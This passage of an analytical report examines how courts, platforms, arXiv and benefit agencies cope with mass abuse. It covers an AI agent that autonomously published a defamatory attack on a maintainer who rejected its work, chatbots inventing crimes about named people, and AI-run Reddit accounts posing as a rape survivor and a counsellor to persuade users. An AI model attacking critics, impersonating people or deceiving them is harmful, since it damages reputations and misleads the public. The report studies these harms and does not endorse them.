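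The operator came forward anonymously later that month. He said he had set up the agent as a social experiment to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and had told it to blog about its work. He gave it very little supervision. When it told him that someone had commented on its work, he usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". He said he had not ordered the attack or read it before the agent published it. He did not explain why he left the agent running for another six days.

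Nobody can verify this account, but the activity record supports parts of it, because the agent published the post eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of work that continued day and night. Shambaugh gives 75% odds that the agent acted without instructions to attack him, 20% that the operator directed or approved the post, and 5% that a person was only pretending to be an AI. The agent's settings file included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down, neither of which is especially sinister.

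If Shambaugh had wanted to sue, he would have had several possible defendants.

| Possible defendant | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- |
| The operator | He is anonymous and says he did not read the post |
| The companies whose AI models he used | He switched between several, so it may be hard to tell which model wrote the post |
| The developer of OpenClaw, the software that ran the agent | It supplied a general tool and apparently had no part in this post |
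| GitHub, the site that hosted the agent's code and blog | Section 230 probably protects it |

The operator is the most obvious defendant. A court could order GitHub and the AI companies to hand over what they know about him, but American courts protect anonymous speakers. Delaware's Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that a plaintiff must produce substantial evidence for the libel claim before a court orders the speaker identified.

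Shambaugh would then have to prove fault. An operator who never read the post did not know it was false, which would make actual malice hard to prove. Negligence is more promising, since the operator gave an agent a public blog and told it to answer critics without asking him, but no court has decided whether that is negligent. The operator has a weaker defence for the days after he learned about the post, when it stayed online even though the agent had apologised. Part of the claim might still fail, because courts usually treat an accusation of prejudice as opinion. Invented facts are a better basis, and Shambaugh says the post contained some.

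Shambaugh wrote that one person with a hundred agents could harm thousands of people. That is plausible, because if each agent published one such attack a day, they would reach as many people in a day and a half as Atas did in more than 20 years. But this incident involved only one agent, one post and one victim. It shows that a tailored attack can appear with almost no effort from the operator. We can't infer how often agents behave like this, because nobody knows how many others had their work rejected and did nothing. The incident also provides no evidence that anyone is running a fleet of agents for this purpose.

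Shambaugh was also unusually well prepared. He recognised that the author was an AI agent, had already removed much of his personal information from the internet, and had time to publish a reply the same day. Someone without those advantages might have suffered more and received far less attention.

### When a chatbot makes the accusation

An AI company is easier to sue than an anonymous operator because it has an address and money, as a newspaper does, but it lacks a newspaper's editor to read each statement before publication.

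The first major American ruling favoured the company. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. It invented a claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from a gun rights group. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025 for three separate reasons, which Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, sets out:

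- **Meaning.** Riehl knew that ChatGPT made things up and had seen several warnings, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the answer as fact. He established within 90 minutes that it was false.
- **Fault.** Walters offered no evidence of what a careful AI company would have done differently. The court said that holding OpenAI negligent merely because it knew ChatGPT could make mistakes would amount to liability without fault. Walters also failed to prove actual malice.
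- **Damage.** Walters admitted that the answer had not harmed him.

The case was too weak to settle much. Goldman points out that if a general warning can defeat a claim, almost nobody will be able to sue over statements a chatbot made up. He also doubts the value of comparing OpenAI with industry practice, since OpenAI largely sets that practice.

Two rulings in 2026 let plaintiffs get further. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google over 22 false statements by its AI products, including accusations of rape and a claim that he had been convicted of assault. In July, Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case. Starbuck said he had warned Google's legal department before any of the 22 statements appeared, and Adams accepted that this could help prove actual malice. Google pointed to its accuracy warnings, but Adams said she needed evidence of what users had seen.

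Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI delivered false statements about him to 2,843,917 people. That number comes from the same AI he accuses of inventing facts. Adams allowed the allegation because Delaware law requires only that a claim be possible at this stage. Starbuck will eventually have to show who received the statements and that the particular people at Google responsible for them acted with actual malice.

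James Keene's case shows why a warning may not solve the problem. Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, says that Google's AI summaries falsely stated in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. He complained, and he says Google privately apologised. A federal judge in Chicago let part of his case continue in September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene now alleges that the summaries repeated the life-sentence claim in June 2026, called him a drug and gun dealer in July, and a former drug kingpin in September.

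A chatbot can produce a new falsehood after the company has dealt with the last one, whereas a newspaper article doesn't change after the paper prints a correction. A complaint about the murder claim is good evidence that Google knew that claim was false, but weaker evidence that anyone there knew about the later ones.

A German court took a stricter view in June 2026. Two publishers in Munich sued after Google's AI summaries linked them to fraudulent schemes and Google did not correct the error after they complained. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* that the court treated the summaries as Google's own words. According to ASIS International (2026), the court issued a temporary injunction and rejected a warning about mistakes as a defence. Google said it would appeal.

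Treating the company as the author would also weaken its claim to Section 230 immunity, which covers content from someone else. The law professors Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that the immunity does not cover text an AI generates. Google did not rely on the immunity when it asked Adams to dismiss Starbuck's claim, so she did not have to decide whether it applied.

The people and companies that brought these cases had enough money or determination to sue. A chatbot could make false accusations against thousands of others who never find out, because only the person who asked sees the answer. Tedone (2026), in *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, expects such victims to struggle with the serious-harm test in England, particularly if the few people who saw the answer suspected it was wrong. An AI company could then cause a lot of harm in total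 through answers that each do too little harm to support a claim.

### Removing lies without removing the truth

Suing the operator puts the cost on the person best placed to supervise an agent. It is also the remedy least likely to suppress true speech, because a judge hears both sides before deciding that a statement is false. But even a hopeless lawsuit is expensive to defend, and a rich person can use one to silence an honest critic. Many American states let defendants have such cases thrown out early and recover their legal fees. Victims can sue the operator only if they can trace the agent to that person.

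The developer can change a model for all its users at once, which no judgment against a single operator can do. The developer's easiest fix may be to stop the model from discussing the person. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT cut off its answer whenever it was about to produce certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue because ChatGPT said he had gone to prison for bribery that he had in fact helped expose. The block prevented ChatGPT from repeating the false claim, but also from describing what he had really done, and it affected everyone else called Brian Hood.

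Making hosts liable after a complaint would get posts down faster. It would also encourage hosts to delete posts rather than investigate, which worried the court in Zeran's case. AI agents make this worse because they can write complaints as easily as accusations. A company with bad reviews could have agents report every one as libel. Requiring a court order first would slow this down, but some people forge court orders. The law professor Eugene Volokh has found dozens of forged orders that people sent to Google to get pages removed from its results.

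A search engine can cut off most of a page's readers by delisting it, even though the page stays online. In *Google v. Equustek*, a dispute over stolen trade secrets, Google had removed 345 of a seller's pages from its Canadian results, but the seller kept moving its material to new pages. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order requiring Google to delist the seller's websites worldwide. Within months a federal judge in California barred enforcement of the order in the United States, again because of Section 230.

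Page-by-page delisting would fail against a fleet that can publish new pages faster than anyone can report them. Google adopted a better approach in June 2021, after The New York Times had reported on Atas and on websites that publish accusations and charge people to remove them. Once someone asks Google to remove a page on such a site, it also demotes similar pages in searches for that person's name. One request can therefore protect a victim from future posts too. Google can limit the risk of demoting true speech by applying this only to sites that charge for removal, but a libel on an ordinary blog, such as MJ Rathbun's, would then not qualify.

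## Platform moderation by account

Someone who finds a libel or a scam on a social network usually complains to the platform first, because a complaint is free and can succeed within hours. American platforms can largely write their own rules, since Section 230 shields them from most claims over what users post. They enforce those rules against accounts, so unlike courts, they can easily act without finding the person behind one. But closing an account stops that person only if it is difficult to get another.

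### Strikes and the price of a new account

Large platforms handle most ordinary violations in roughly this order:

1. A user reports a post, or the platform's software flags it.
2. Software or a human moderator compares the post with the rules.
3. If the post breaks a rule, the platform removes it and records a strike against the account.
4. Further strikes bring longer restrictions and finally the loss of the account. On YouTube, three strikes within 90 days normally end a channel.
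5. The user can appeal.

The sequence treats an account as if it were a person. A strike warns the user that they may lose the account if they offend again. That matters to someone with ten years of photos and 300 friends there, because a new account would not restore them. A scammer's account has no such history, so the scammer loses only the price of a replacement.

Suppose a scammer earns an average of two cents from each message. The figures are invented, but they show what the outcome depends on.

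| Platform's rule | Messages sent before suspension | Takings | Cost of a new account | Profit per account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three strikes | 200 | $4.00 | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| One strike | 40 | $0.80 | $1.00 | –$0.20 |
| One strike, cheaper accounts | 40 | $0.80 | $0.30 | $0.50 |

Under the three-strike rule, the scammer makes $3 each time and can start again as often as they like. Suspending accounts after one strike makes the scheme unprofitable until new accounts get cheaper, and AI agents may well make them cheaper. The platform can't keep tightening the rule, because even under a one-strike rule an honest user can lose ten years of photos over one misjudged joke.

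### A billion removals in a quarter

Platforms now remove most fake accounts without waiting for a strike. Facebook's owner, Meta (2026), told a British parliamentary committee that Facebook acted against about 1.1 billion fake accounts in the last three months of 2025, and that its software found 99.9% of them before any user complained. That is about 12 million a day. The quarterly total had ranged from 1.4 billion in late 2024 to 687 million in the spring of 2025.

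According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, these numbers exclude the millions of sign-ups Meta blocks every day and include harmless profiles in the name of a business or a pet. TikTok's US business, which publishes some figures for blocked sign-ups, removed more than 14 million fake accounts in the second quarter of 2026 and stopped nearly 65 million spam accounts at creation, according to *TikTok US shares second-quarter account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026). Sign-up is the best point to intervene, because the account has not yet reached anybody.

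A high count of removed accounts can mean good enforcement or a lot of fakes. Facebook removed 6.5 billion fake accounts in 2019, 2.62 billion in 2023 and 3.5 billion in 2025, according to figures that PPC Land (2026) takes from VAB, a trade body for video advertisers. Nobody could tell from those totals whether users were safer in 2023 than in 2019. The share of fakes among the accounts still active is more informative. Meta (2026) estimated it at 4% of Facebook's daily active people in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth, even though quarterly removals rose from 692 million to 1.1 billion. If Facebook has around 2 billion daily users, 5% is about 100 million fake accounts.

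### Removing whole networks

Because single accounts are so easy to create, platforms also look for groups of accounts that one operator controls. Meta's policy, according to its *Security* page, is to remove each hostile network as a whole, which makes it harder for the group to continue with any remaining accounts. For influence campaigns, the offence is "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", meaning that accounts work together under false identities to mislead people. The posts themselves may be lawful and even true, so an account with no strikes can be removed along with the rest.

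Investigators connect the accounts through several kinds of signal, and AI-written posts affect them differently.

| Signal | What it can reveal | Effect of varied AI-written posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared devices | A few phones or computers run a great many accounts | None, since the wording has nothing to do with the device |
| Timing | Accounts sign up in bursts or post within moments of one another | Little by itself |
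| Repeated text | Many accounts publish the same or nearly the same words | Severe, because no two posts need match |

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes cases in which the wording of posts hardly mattered. Meta removed more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that used AI-generated images to find victims for a gift-card fraud. A small number of devices ran a disproportionate share of them. In another case, someone had mass-produced about 575,000 accounts in Pakistan and left them dormant, probably for later sale or use. No strike system could have caught these accounts, because they had posted almost nothing. Meta noticed oddities in the accounts' registrations, including supposedly Hindi names that no Hindi speaker could pronounce.

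Every influence network that Meta described in the same report used generative AI in some way. A commercial operation in Israel used automated accounts to write comments relevant to each post and make its main accounts look popular. Meta removed 215 Facebook and 1,044 Instagram accounts. Meta concludes that detection based on behaviour still works against AI-enabled campaigns. That is believable for the networks it caught, but Meta cannot count the ones it missed, and a network that used AI more skilfully would be more likely to escape detection.

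Meta acknowledges that operators come back. Doppelganger, a Russian campaign it has fought since 2022, stopped for over a month early in 2026 and then resumed. The organisations behind it also ran several smaller, more varied campaigns. User reports about the celebrities scammers impersonated most often fell by over 80%, but scammers had also begun to pose as doctors, soldiers and financial advisers, whose identities are harder for victims to check.

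A takedown is more effective if it reaches things that are harder to replace than accounts. In May 2026 Meta removed more than 1.4 million accounts, Pages and Groups linked to scam centres, in an operation with American and Thai authorities. Coinbase froze over $3 million in cryptocurrency, SpaceX cut off thousands of satellite internet kits, and the Thai police arrested 63 people, or about one person for every 22,000 of Meta's removals.

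### Advertisers with hundreds of strikes

Scam ads should be easier to control than fake profiles because advertisers make payments that the platform can trace. In November 2025 Reuters reported, based on Meta's internal documents, that the company had projected about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods (*Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, The Pulitzer Prizes). Meta also estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion scam ads a day.

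Meta had a strike system for advertisers, but the limits were very high. Some "high value accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without Meta closing them, according to Reuters findings quoted in *Bombshell report exposes how Meta relied on scam ad profits*. VAB, citing press coverage from May 2025, puts the usual limit at 8 to 32 strikes for financial fraud. VAB's members compete with Meta for advertising money, but the Reuters figure suggests that VAB is not exaggerating Meta's tolerance.

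Meta banned an advertiser only if it was at least 95% certain of fraud, PPC Land reports. Below that level, it charged suspected fraudsters more for their ads. If 1,000 advertisers each have a 90% chance of being fraudulent, the 95% rule lets about 900 fraudsters keep advertising so that about 100 honest businesses can keep their accounts. The higher price resembles Katyal's idea of making crime more expensive. But the extra money goes to Meta, not the victims, and scammers who make enough profit can still pay it.

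Meta called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and declined to give an updated one, according to the British consumer group Which? (2025). It also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by more than half in 15 months. Meta removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). That total can't be compared with the 15 billion shown each day, because one ad may appear on thousands of screens.

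The fall in user reports is encouraging but weak evidence that fewer people lost money. Meta notes in its threat report that users often don't recognise scam posts and so never report them. The Consumer Federation of America, which sued Meta in April 2026, alleges that the company ignored or wrongly rejected the vast majority of users' scam reports. People who get no response may stop reporting.

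In this case the strikes failed mainly because Meta set the limits so high. Better detection would not help much if the platform kept the same limits. Unlike a mailbox provider, which earns nothing from the spam it blocks, Meta loses a paying customer with every advertiser it bans. Meta earned about $18 billion from Chinese advertisers alone in 2024, of which roughly $3 billion came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other prohibited activity, according to a later Reuters report described in Fortune (2025).

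### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Fake accounts are harder for a platform to notice when each behaves like an ordinary user. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran such accounts, without permission, on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The AI-run accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months, The Decoder reports. Some posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The accounts received 137 "deltas", which a person who starts a discussion can award to comments that changed their mind.

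That is one delta for every 13 comments. It is hard to judge how impressive this is without a comparison to human comments on the same discussions, and Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports that the researchers decided not to publish their results. A delta also records what someone said they thought at that moment, in a forum whose members have volunteered to be persuaded.

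The experiment is more informative about moderation. Together, the accounts posted only about 15 comments a day, so volume alone was unlikely to expose them. Reddit's chief legal officer said that the company had still detected many of them, and the moderators noted in their announcement that Reddit had removed some before the experiment became public. But according to 404 Media, the legal officer also said that neither the moderators nor the company knew about the experiment beforehand. The moderators learned that one research team was behind the accounts only when the researchers told them. Reddit then banned the remaining accounts and prepared legal demands against the university and the research team.

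The forum's members had not agreed to take part, and the moderators objected that members did not visit the forum to debate with AI. The university stood by its approval of the study but warned the lead researcher, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit could make legal demands only because it knew who was responsible, and an operator who never came forward would, at worst, have lost some accounts.

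### Malicious AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn about fleets of agents that coordinate with one another, which the Zurich accounts didn't need to do. The agents they describe join online communities and imitate how people there behave. The researchers worry most about false consensus. People judge what is normal partly by what others around them seem to think, so an operator may not need a persuasive argument if enough apparent neighbours repeat a weak one. In a local group where 15 people post regularly, 20 agents would be the majority.

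Each account in a swarm might follow every rule, so account-based moderation would have no grounds for a strike. The offence would be the coordination between accounts, but one of its main signs, repeated text, would be missing. Schroeder and colleagues favour several defences, including continuous monitoring for unusual coordination and ways to prove that an account belongs to a real person.

The paper is a forecast argued by a large group of researchers, who did not measure any actual swarm and who write that the eventual effect of swarms "is not predetermined". *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a follow-up by Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), covers the risks for democracy and development in Africa.

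Meta's August 2026 threat report offers the best recent check on the forecast, and its evidence is mixed. Meta had not yet seen hostile groups use AI agents extensively, though it expects its present advantage to shrink. One Russian network used personas fairly close to those in the forecast. It invented a think tank, the "International Burke Institute", and staffed it with fictional analysts who had AI-generated photos, biographies and videos. The network spent about $6,400 on ads, yet only about 200 accounts followed its Pages and another 200 its Instagram accounts, so convincing personas evidently do not guarantee an audience. But Meta found the network only after OpenAI shared information about it, so Meta's own detection had apparently missed it.

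### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

A platform could also limit what everyone may do instead of looking for bad accounts. arXiv, a free online archive where scientists post papers before journals review them, is a good test because its accounts match people far more closely than Facebook's do. Authors publish under their real names, and a newcomer generally needs an endorsement from an established author.

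Monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators were seeing more papers with little substance. On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, a cap it described as a stopgap response to AI in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, a record at the time, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*.

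A cap on each submitter removes only the papers above the limit. Suppose 100 people submit ten papers each in a month and 39,000 people submit one each, for a total of 40,000. A cap of two papers cuts the first group's submissions from 1,000 to 200. If the second group then grows by just over 2%, the total returns to 40,000. Even if arXiv lowered the cap to one paper, it would not affect the second group.

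The October record does not prove that the cap failed. October has one more day than September, and the daily rate rose by only about 1%. Doubling in two years means growth of about 3% a month, so the cap may have slowed the increase, or October may have been an unremarkable month. Either way, the moderators had more papers to read. The cap also delays a careful researcher who finishes three good papers at once.

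The growth at arXiv is probably more like the rise in lawsuits by people without lawyers than like spam, because most of the people behind the growth are doing nothing wrong.

Penalties are more likely to work at arXiv than on a social network. In May 2026, arXiv announced one-year bans for authors who submit obviously unchecked AI output, 404 Media reports. A scientist cannot easily replace a name that carries a career's publications, so even one ban is a serious threat. arXiv's scientific director told CERN Courier (2026) that a ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that do not exist or stray remarks left in by the AI model. This standard protects honest authors from bans based on guesses about their writing style. But an author who deletes the stray remarks and checks the references can still submit up to two worthless papers a month.

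### Reasons and appeals in the European Union

Platforms make these decisions very quickly, and some are wrong. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its enforcement at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one action in 11 or 12 was a mistake. Meta had earlier described its mistakes as less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Both figures can be correct, because the first is based on enforcement actions and the second on all content, most of which nobody challenged. Neither gives the error rate for closed accounts. If Facebook was wrong about one in 1,000 of the 1.1 billion accounts it acted against in late 2025, more than a million people or businesses lost an account unfairly in three months.

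Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that when AI wrongly bans an account, another AI system often handles the appeal. Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its decisions independently, has agreed for the first time to examine how Meta disables accounts.

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users stronger rights. It has applied in full since February 2024, with exemptions for small companies. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must tell the user which law or rule they broke, what facts it relied on and whether software made the decision. The user has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not use software alone to decide the complaint. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to a certified independent body. The platform pays that body's fees if the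 user wins, though the body's decision does not bind either side.

These rights are designed for cases with one user, one decision and one set of facts, such as a strike for a single post, and they fit a network takedown badly. If Meta closes 500,000 accounts because a few devices ran them, the evidence against each account consists largely of what the others did. Someone whose account Meta closed by mistake, perhaps because they shared a computer with the operator, cannot easily answer evidence about strangers. The platform also has a reason to keep its explanation vague, because the operator could learn from a precise one how the platform detected the network.

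The Act makes some allowance for this by letting platforms remove deceptive high-volume commercial content without giving individual reasons, which covers much of what spam accounts post. But a political influence campaign is not commercial, so its accounts keep the right to reasons. The Act also requires platforms to temporarily ignore complaints from anyone who frequently files plainly unfounded ones, but that rule again depends on recognising the same person behind many accounts.

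Agents could make appeals as easy to file as accounts are to create. If the owners of one in 1,000 of those 1.1 billion accounts appealed, and each appeal took five minutes to review, Meta would need about 180 full-time reviewers to handle them within the quarter. If agents appealed on behalf of one account in ten, it would need over 18,000. The legal duty covers only EU users, so the actual workload would be smaller, but it would grow by the same factor of 100. Real people who appealed would have to wait while reviewers dealt with appeals from fake accounts.

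If the platform treated the appeals as one case, a reviewer could examine the evidence for the network once, which would save most of that work. This would be fair to the operator, who has one defence however many accounts there were. But the platform would still need to separately review the account of the person who merely shared a computer, after finding it among half a million others. Police and regulators seldom do this sorting for the platform. In one of its reports under the Act, Meta (2025) listed only 490 orders from EU authorities for information about financial fraud on Facebook, and 60 about fake or impersonating accounts.

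## Insurance and benefit claims

Someone who files a false insurance or benefit claim sends it to an institution whose job is to pay claims, whereas a scammer with a fake account has to persuade somebody to pay. Most claims are genuine, and slow checks hurt people who have lost a job or a car, so insurers and benefit agencies try to pay quickly and investigate only a few claims.

### From claim to payment

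A typical insurance claim goes through these steps:

1. The customer reports a loss by phone or online, and the insurer checks that the policy covers it.
2. The customer sends evidence, such as photographs, receipts or a repair estimate.
3. An adjuster, who assesses losses for the insurer, decides what to pay. Software decides many small claims, sometimes within minutes.
4. The adjuster or the software refers a few suspicious claims to investigators, who may interview the customer or inspect the damage.

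Photographs and receipts are useful evidence only if faking them is a lot of trouble relative to the payout. Referral works best if each person claims rarely. A household that reports three stolen watches in a year stands out, but the same three reports would not if they came from apparently unrelated households.

Unemployment agencies normally have better evidence, because much of it comes from someone other than the claimant. *Washington's Unemployment Benefit Programs in 2020* (Washington State Auditor's Office, 2021) explains that the state's Employment Security Department compares an applicant's wages with employers' tax filings. Within a day, the department also asks the last employer why the job ended. It pays nothing for the first week of unemployment, which saves money and gives it time to compare records before paying.

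### Washington State in May 2020

The CARES Act of March 2020 removed several of these checks to get help quickly to people who had lost work in the pandemic. It created a programme for the self-employed and others who could not normally claim, and let them confirm their own eligibility by ticking a box. States had to backdate payments to the day applicants said they had lost work, so a false claim could collect several weeks' money at once. The Act also offered states federal money to drop the waiting week, which Washington's governor had already decided to do.

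Washington received more than 180,000 claims in one week in late March. The weekly total passed 10,000 only four times in 2019. The department reassigned its fraud investigators to answer phones, and some of its fraud-detection tools weren't working.

In late April a federal agency told one of those investigators that someone had filed claims in the names of people who still worked for the City of Seattle. More reports followed, but managers took several weeks to realise how large the problem was. On 14 May the Secret Service issued an alert about the fraud, and the department stopped all payments for two days. In the two weeks around that date, the department paid about $570 million on more than 100,000 false claims. Its known losses for all of 2020 were $647 million.

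The true figure may be higher because staff did not run earlier claims through the improved tools they introduced later. KPQ's *State Auditor Says Potentially $1.1 Billion in Unemployment Fraud Claims* reports that the auditor's office listed another $461 million in questionable payments, but the department said it had found most of those to be legitimate.

The auditors concluded that the missing waiting week probably made little difference to how many fraudsters got paid, because the department's tools could not have recognised the claims even with an extra week. It did increase the amount each one received. That reasoning covers only the department's own tools, and a delay also gives employers and victims time to report a false claim before the first payment, if somebody is free to read the reports.

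### Scattered Canary and the other claimants

The security company Agari had been tracking a Nigerian criminal group that it called Scattered Canary, and linked it to these claims:

| Programme | Dates in 2020 | False claims found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal relief payments | 15–29 April | 82 |
| Washington unemployment benefit | From 29 April | 174 |
| Massachusetts unemployment benefit | 15–16 May | 17 |
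| Hawaii unemployment benefit | 17 May | 2 |

The tax authority accepted at least 30 of the 82 relief claims, and Massachusetts accepted all 17 it received. The group used 259 variations of a single Gmail address, so it could read all the replies in one inbox. Gmail ignores full stops in an address, so j.smith and js.mith reach the same inbox, but government websites treated each variation as a different person. Agari also found 47 prepaid card accounts that received the money, each in the name of a person whose identity the group had stolen.

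The documented claims by Scattered Canary account for only a tiny part of Washington's losses, though news reports often attribute those losses to the group. It would take about 575 groups filing 174 claims each to produce 100,000 claims. Scattered Canary may have filed many more than Agari saw, and the auditors think other organised groups took part.

ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, described several ways of filing in bulk. Someone used one Social Security number to file claims in 40 states, and 29 of them paid a total of $222,532. A bot repeatedly completed New York's application form. Other fraudsters hired people in low-wage countries to type in the stolen details, which could cost less than maintaining a bot. Washington's auditors think hired typists also helped claims escape detection. A guide for sale online warned buyers to type their answers into New York's form because the form's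 software looked for pasted text.

An AI agent could do this typing but would save little, since the typists earned only pennies per task. AI is likely to help fraudsters more where an agency asks for supporting documents. When Congress extended the programme for the self-employed in December 2020, it began requiring proof of past work, such as pay stubs or tax records. An image generator can fake these much more easily than a typist can.

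### Recovering the money

By March 2021 Washington had recovered $370 million, or 57% of its known losses. Banks returned most of it, for example when the name on a payment did not match the account. The department expected the police and federal agencies to recover at least $3 million. Banks were a useful chokepoint, as they had been for spam, though some hesitated to return money from frozen accounts in case the claims were genuine.

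The national record is much worse. *Unemployment Insurance* (2023), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office, estimates that $100 billion to $135 billion of the unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic were fraudulent, or 11% to 15% of the total. GAO had previously estimated over $60 billion, and the Labor Department's inspector general had estimated more than $76 billion, according to RealClearPolicy (2023). The Labor Department objected that the new estimate was probably too high.

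States had identified only $5.3 billion in fraudulent overpayments by then. They had recovered $1.2 billion, about 1% of GAO's lower figure for the losses. An earlier GAO report, also titled *Unemployment Insurance*, counts more than 1,200 indictments or initial charges from the inspector general's investigations by January 2023, or about one for every $83 million lost by the same figure.

One of the people charged was Abidemi Rufai, an aide to a Nigerian state governor, who had filed over 100 claims in Washington and others elsewhere. He used the Gmail trick too. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, had received 652 applications for tax refunds from variations of his Gmail address and had been investigating the address for several years. Washington paid him more than $350,000 anyway. He pleaded guilty, and in 2022 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison.

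### Genuine claimants behind the new checks

Washington reacted quickly once managers understood what was happening. If the harm became plainly visible in late April, the adaptation lag was about three weeks, and the department made no significant payments to fraudsters afterwards. But the Labor Department's inspector general had warned in 2002 about claims filed under stolen identities, and the lag was 18 years if measured from that warning.

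Other states took longer. California stopped accepting new applications for two weeks in September 2020 and then introduced an automated identity check. Until then it had few defences against even crude repetition, and *Fraud in unemployment insurance* (2021) reports that more than 1,700 claims came from one address. The state refused payment on 1.6 million claims because it could not confirm who had made them, but paid $10.4 billion on almost 597,000 others with the same problem.

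Many people entitled to benefits had to wait. Washington's new controls significantly delayed payments, and from late autumn its call centre could handle only a small share of the calls from people asking about their claims. California's Legislative Analyst's Office reported in 2022 that the state had halted 1.1 million claims that Thomson Reuters fraud-scoring software had marked as suspicious, and that about 600,000 of them later proved genuine. The head of the Thomson Reuters unit that helps states detect false claims had told ProPublica in 2021 that 40% to 50% of the claims his group analysed looked highly suspect. A claim's suspicious appearance is evidently weak evidence of fraud when millions of people lose their jobs at once, move in with relatives and share a bank account.

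### Three refunds per bank account

A thief with a list of stolen identities can file a tax return for each one and direct all the refunds to one bank account. In 2008, TIGTA, the inspector general's office that audits the IRS, recommended a limit on refunds per account after finding cases in which thousands of refunds had gone to the same account. The IRS refused, partly because it had found a similar control difficult to operate in the past.

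Cohn (2012) reports that by 2012 TIGTA had found ten accounts that had received a total of 4,157 potentially fraudulent refunds, worth $6.7 million. One account had received 590 refunds totalling $909,267, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The IRS was reluctant to allow only one refund per account because several people may share an account. In September 2013 TIGTA (2013) reported that there was still no limit.

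The limit took effect in January 2015, about seven years after the recommendation. IRS's *Direct deposit limits* explains that an account or prepaid card can receive up to three refunds electronically. The IRS sends any further refunds as paper cheques, which take about four weeks. Few other measures affect fraudsters so much more than honest claimants. A thief who wanted 590 electronic refunds would now need 197 accounts, while a family of five that shares an account would get two of its refunds late.

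TIGTA's *Continued Refinement of the Return Review Program Identity Theft Detection Models* (2015) examined the first weeks of the limit of three direct deposits per account. Of 48.4 million returns with a direct deposit request, about 45,000 listed an account that appeared more than three times. The IRS converted 12,680 refunds to cheques, but programming errors let more than 5,500 others through.

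Recipients cashed 90% of the cheques. Banks usually ask for identification before cashing a Treasury cheque, so many of these people were probably honest, though TIGTA did not check. The remaining 1,234 cheques were worth about $2.8 million, so the conversions saved at most about that much in those weeks. The figures exclude any thieves who gave up because they saw the limit coming and any who opened more accounts.

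A per-account limit would have stopped only part of the unemployment fraud of 2020. In its alert, the Secret Service described people outside Washington who received several claimants' benefits in one account, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2020). A limit would have blocked some of those payments, but not payments to prepaid accounts that fraudsters opened separately in each victim's name.

Filters that look for clusters of returns with the same address or bank account stopped far more tax fraud. By October 2014 the IRS had used one to identify 517,316 returns and block about $3.1 billion, TIGTA reports. When a filter flags a return for possible identity theft, the IRS holds the refund until the taxpayer confirms their identity. In the first five months of 2015 two of its systems produced these results:

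| Which system flagged the return | Returns flagged | Share that proved genuine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older system only, based on fixed rules | 381,377 | 63.4% |
| Newer system only, based on statistical models | 400,617 | 28.8% |
| Both | 334,365 | 8.1% |

The filters delayed refunds for roughly 389,000 genuine taxpayers, including a small number flagged by a third system. The last row suggests that the IRS could reduce that number by holding a refund automatically when both systems flag it and using a quicker, less intrusive check when only one does. It would still have to follow up refunds flagged by one system, because these involved more identity thieves in total than refunds flagged by both.

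### Private insurers' figures for 2025

Private insurers also report rising fraud, though not on the scale of 2020. British insurers detected fraudulent claims worth £1.34 billion in 2025, up 14% from 2024, according to Association of British Insurers figures in Actuarial Post's *Insurers detect £1.34 billion of bogus claims*. The number of cases fell 2.7% to 93,900, and the average case was worth £14,300.

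Aviva, one of the largest British insurers, detected more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million. It called this a record, but the total includes Direct Line for the first time, following Aviva's purchase of the company in July 2025, so it doesn't measure how much fraud grew. Admiral's *The White Lie Effect* (2026) reports a 71% rise in detected fraud, from £50.9 million to £86.8 million. Admiral attributes the rise to more exaggeration and better detection, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Zurich found £109.3 million in 12 months across only 4,359 claims, an average of about £25,000 (Simms, 2026, *Zurich detects record £109.3m of fraudulent claims*).

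These totals cover only the fraud that insurers caught, so they rise when fraud increases and also when investigators improve. Nobody can count the claims that fooled insurers, but the ABI estimates that a similar amount of fraud may go undetected, according to Insurance Times' *Claims director says insurer is 'committed to tackling fraud'*.

### Mass claiming or many small lies

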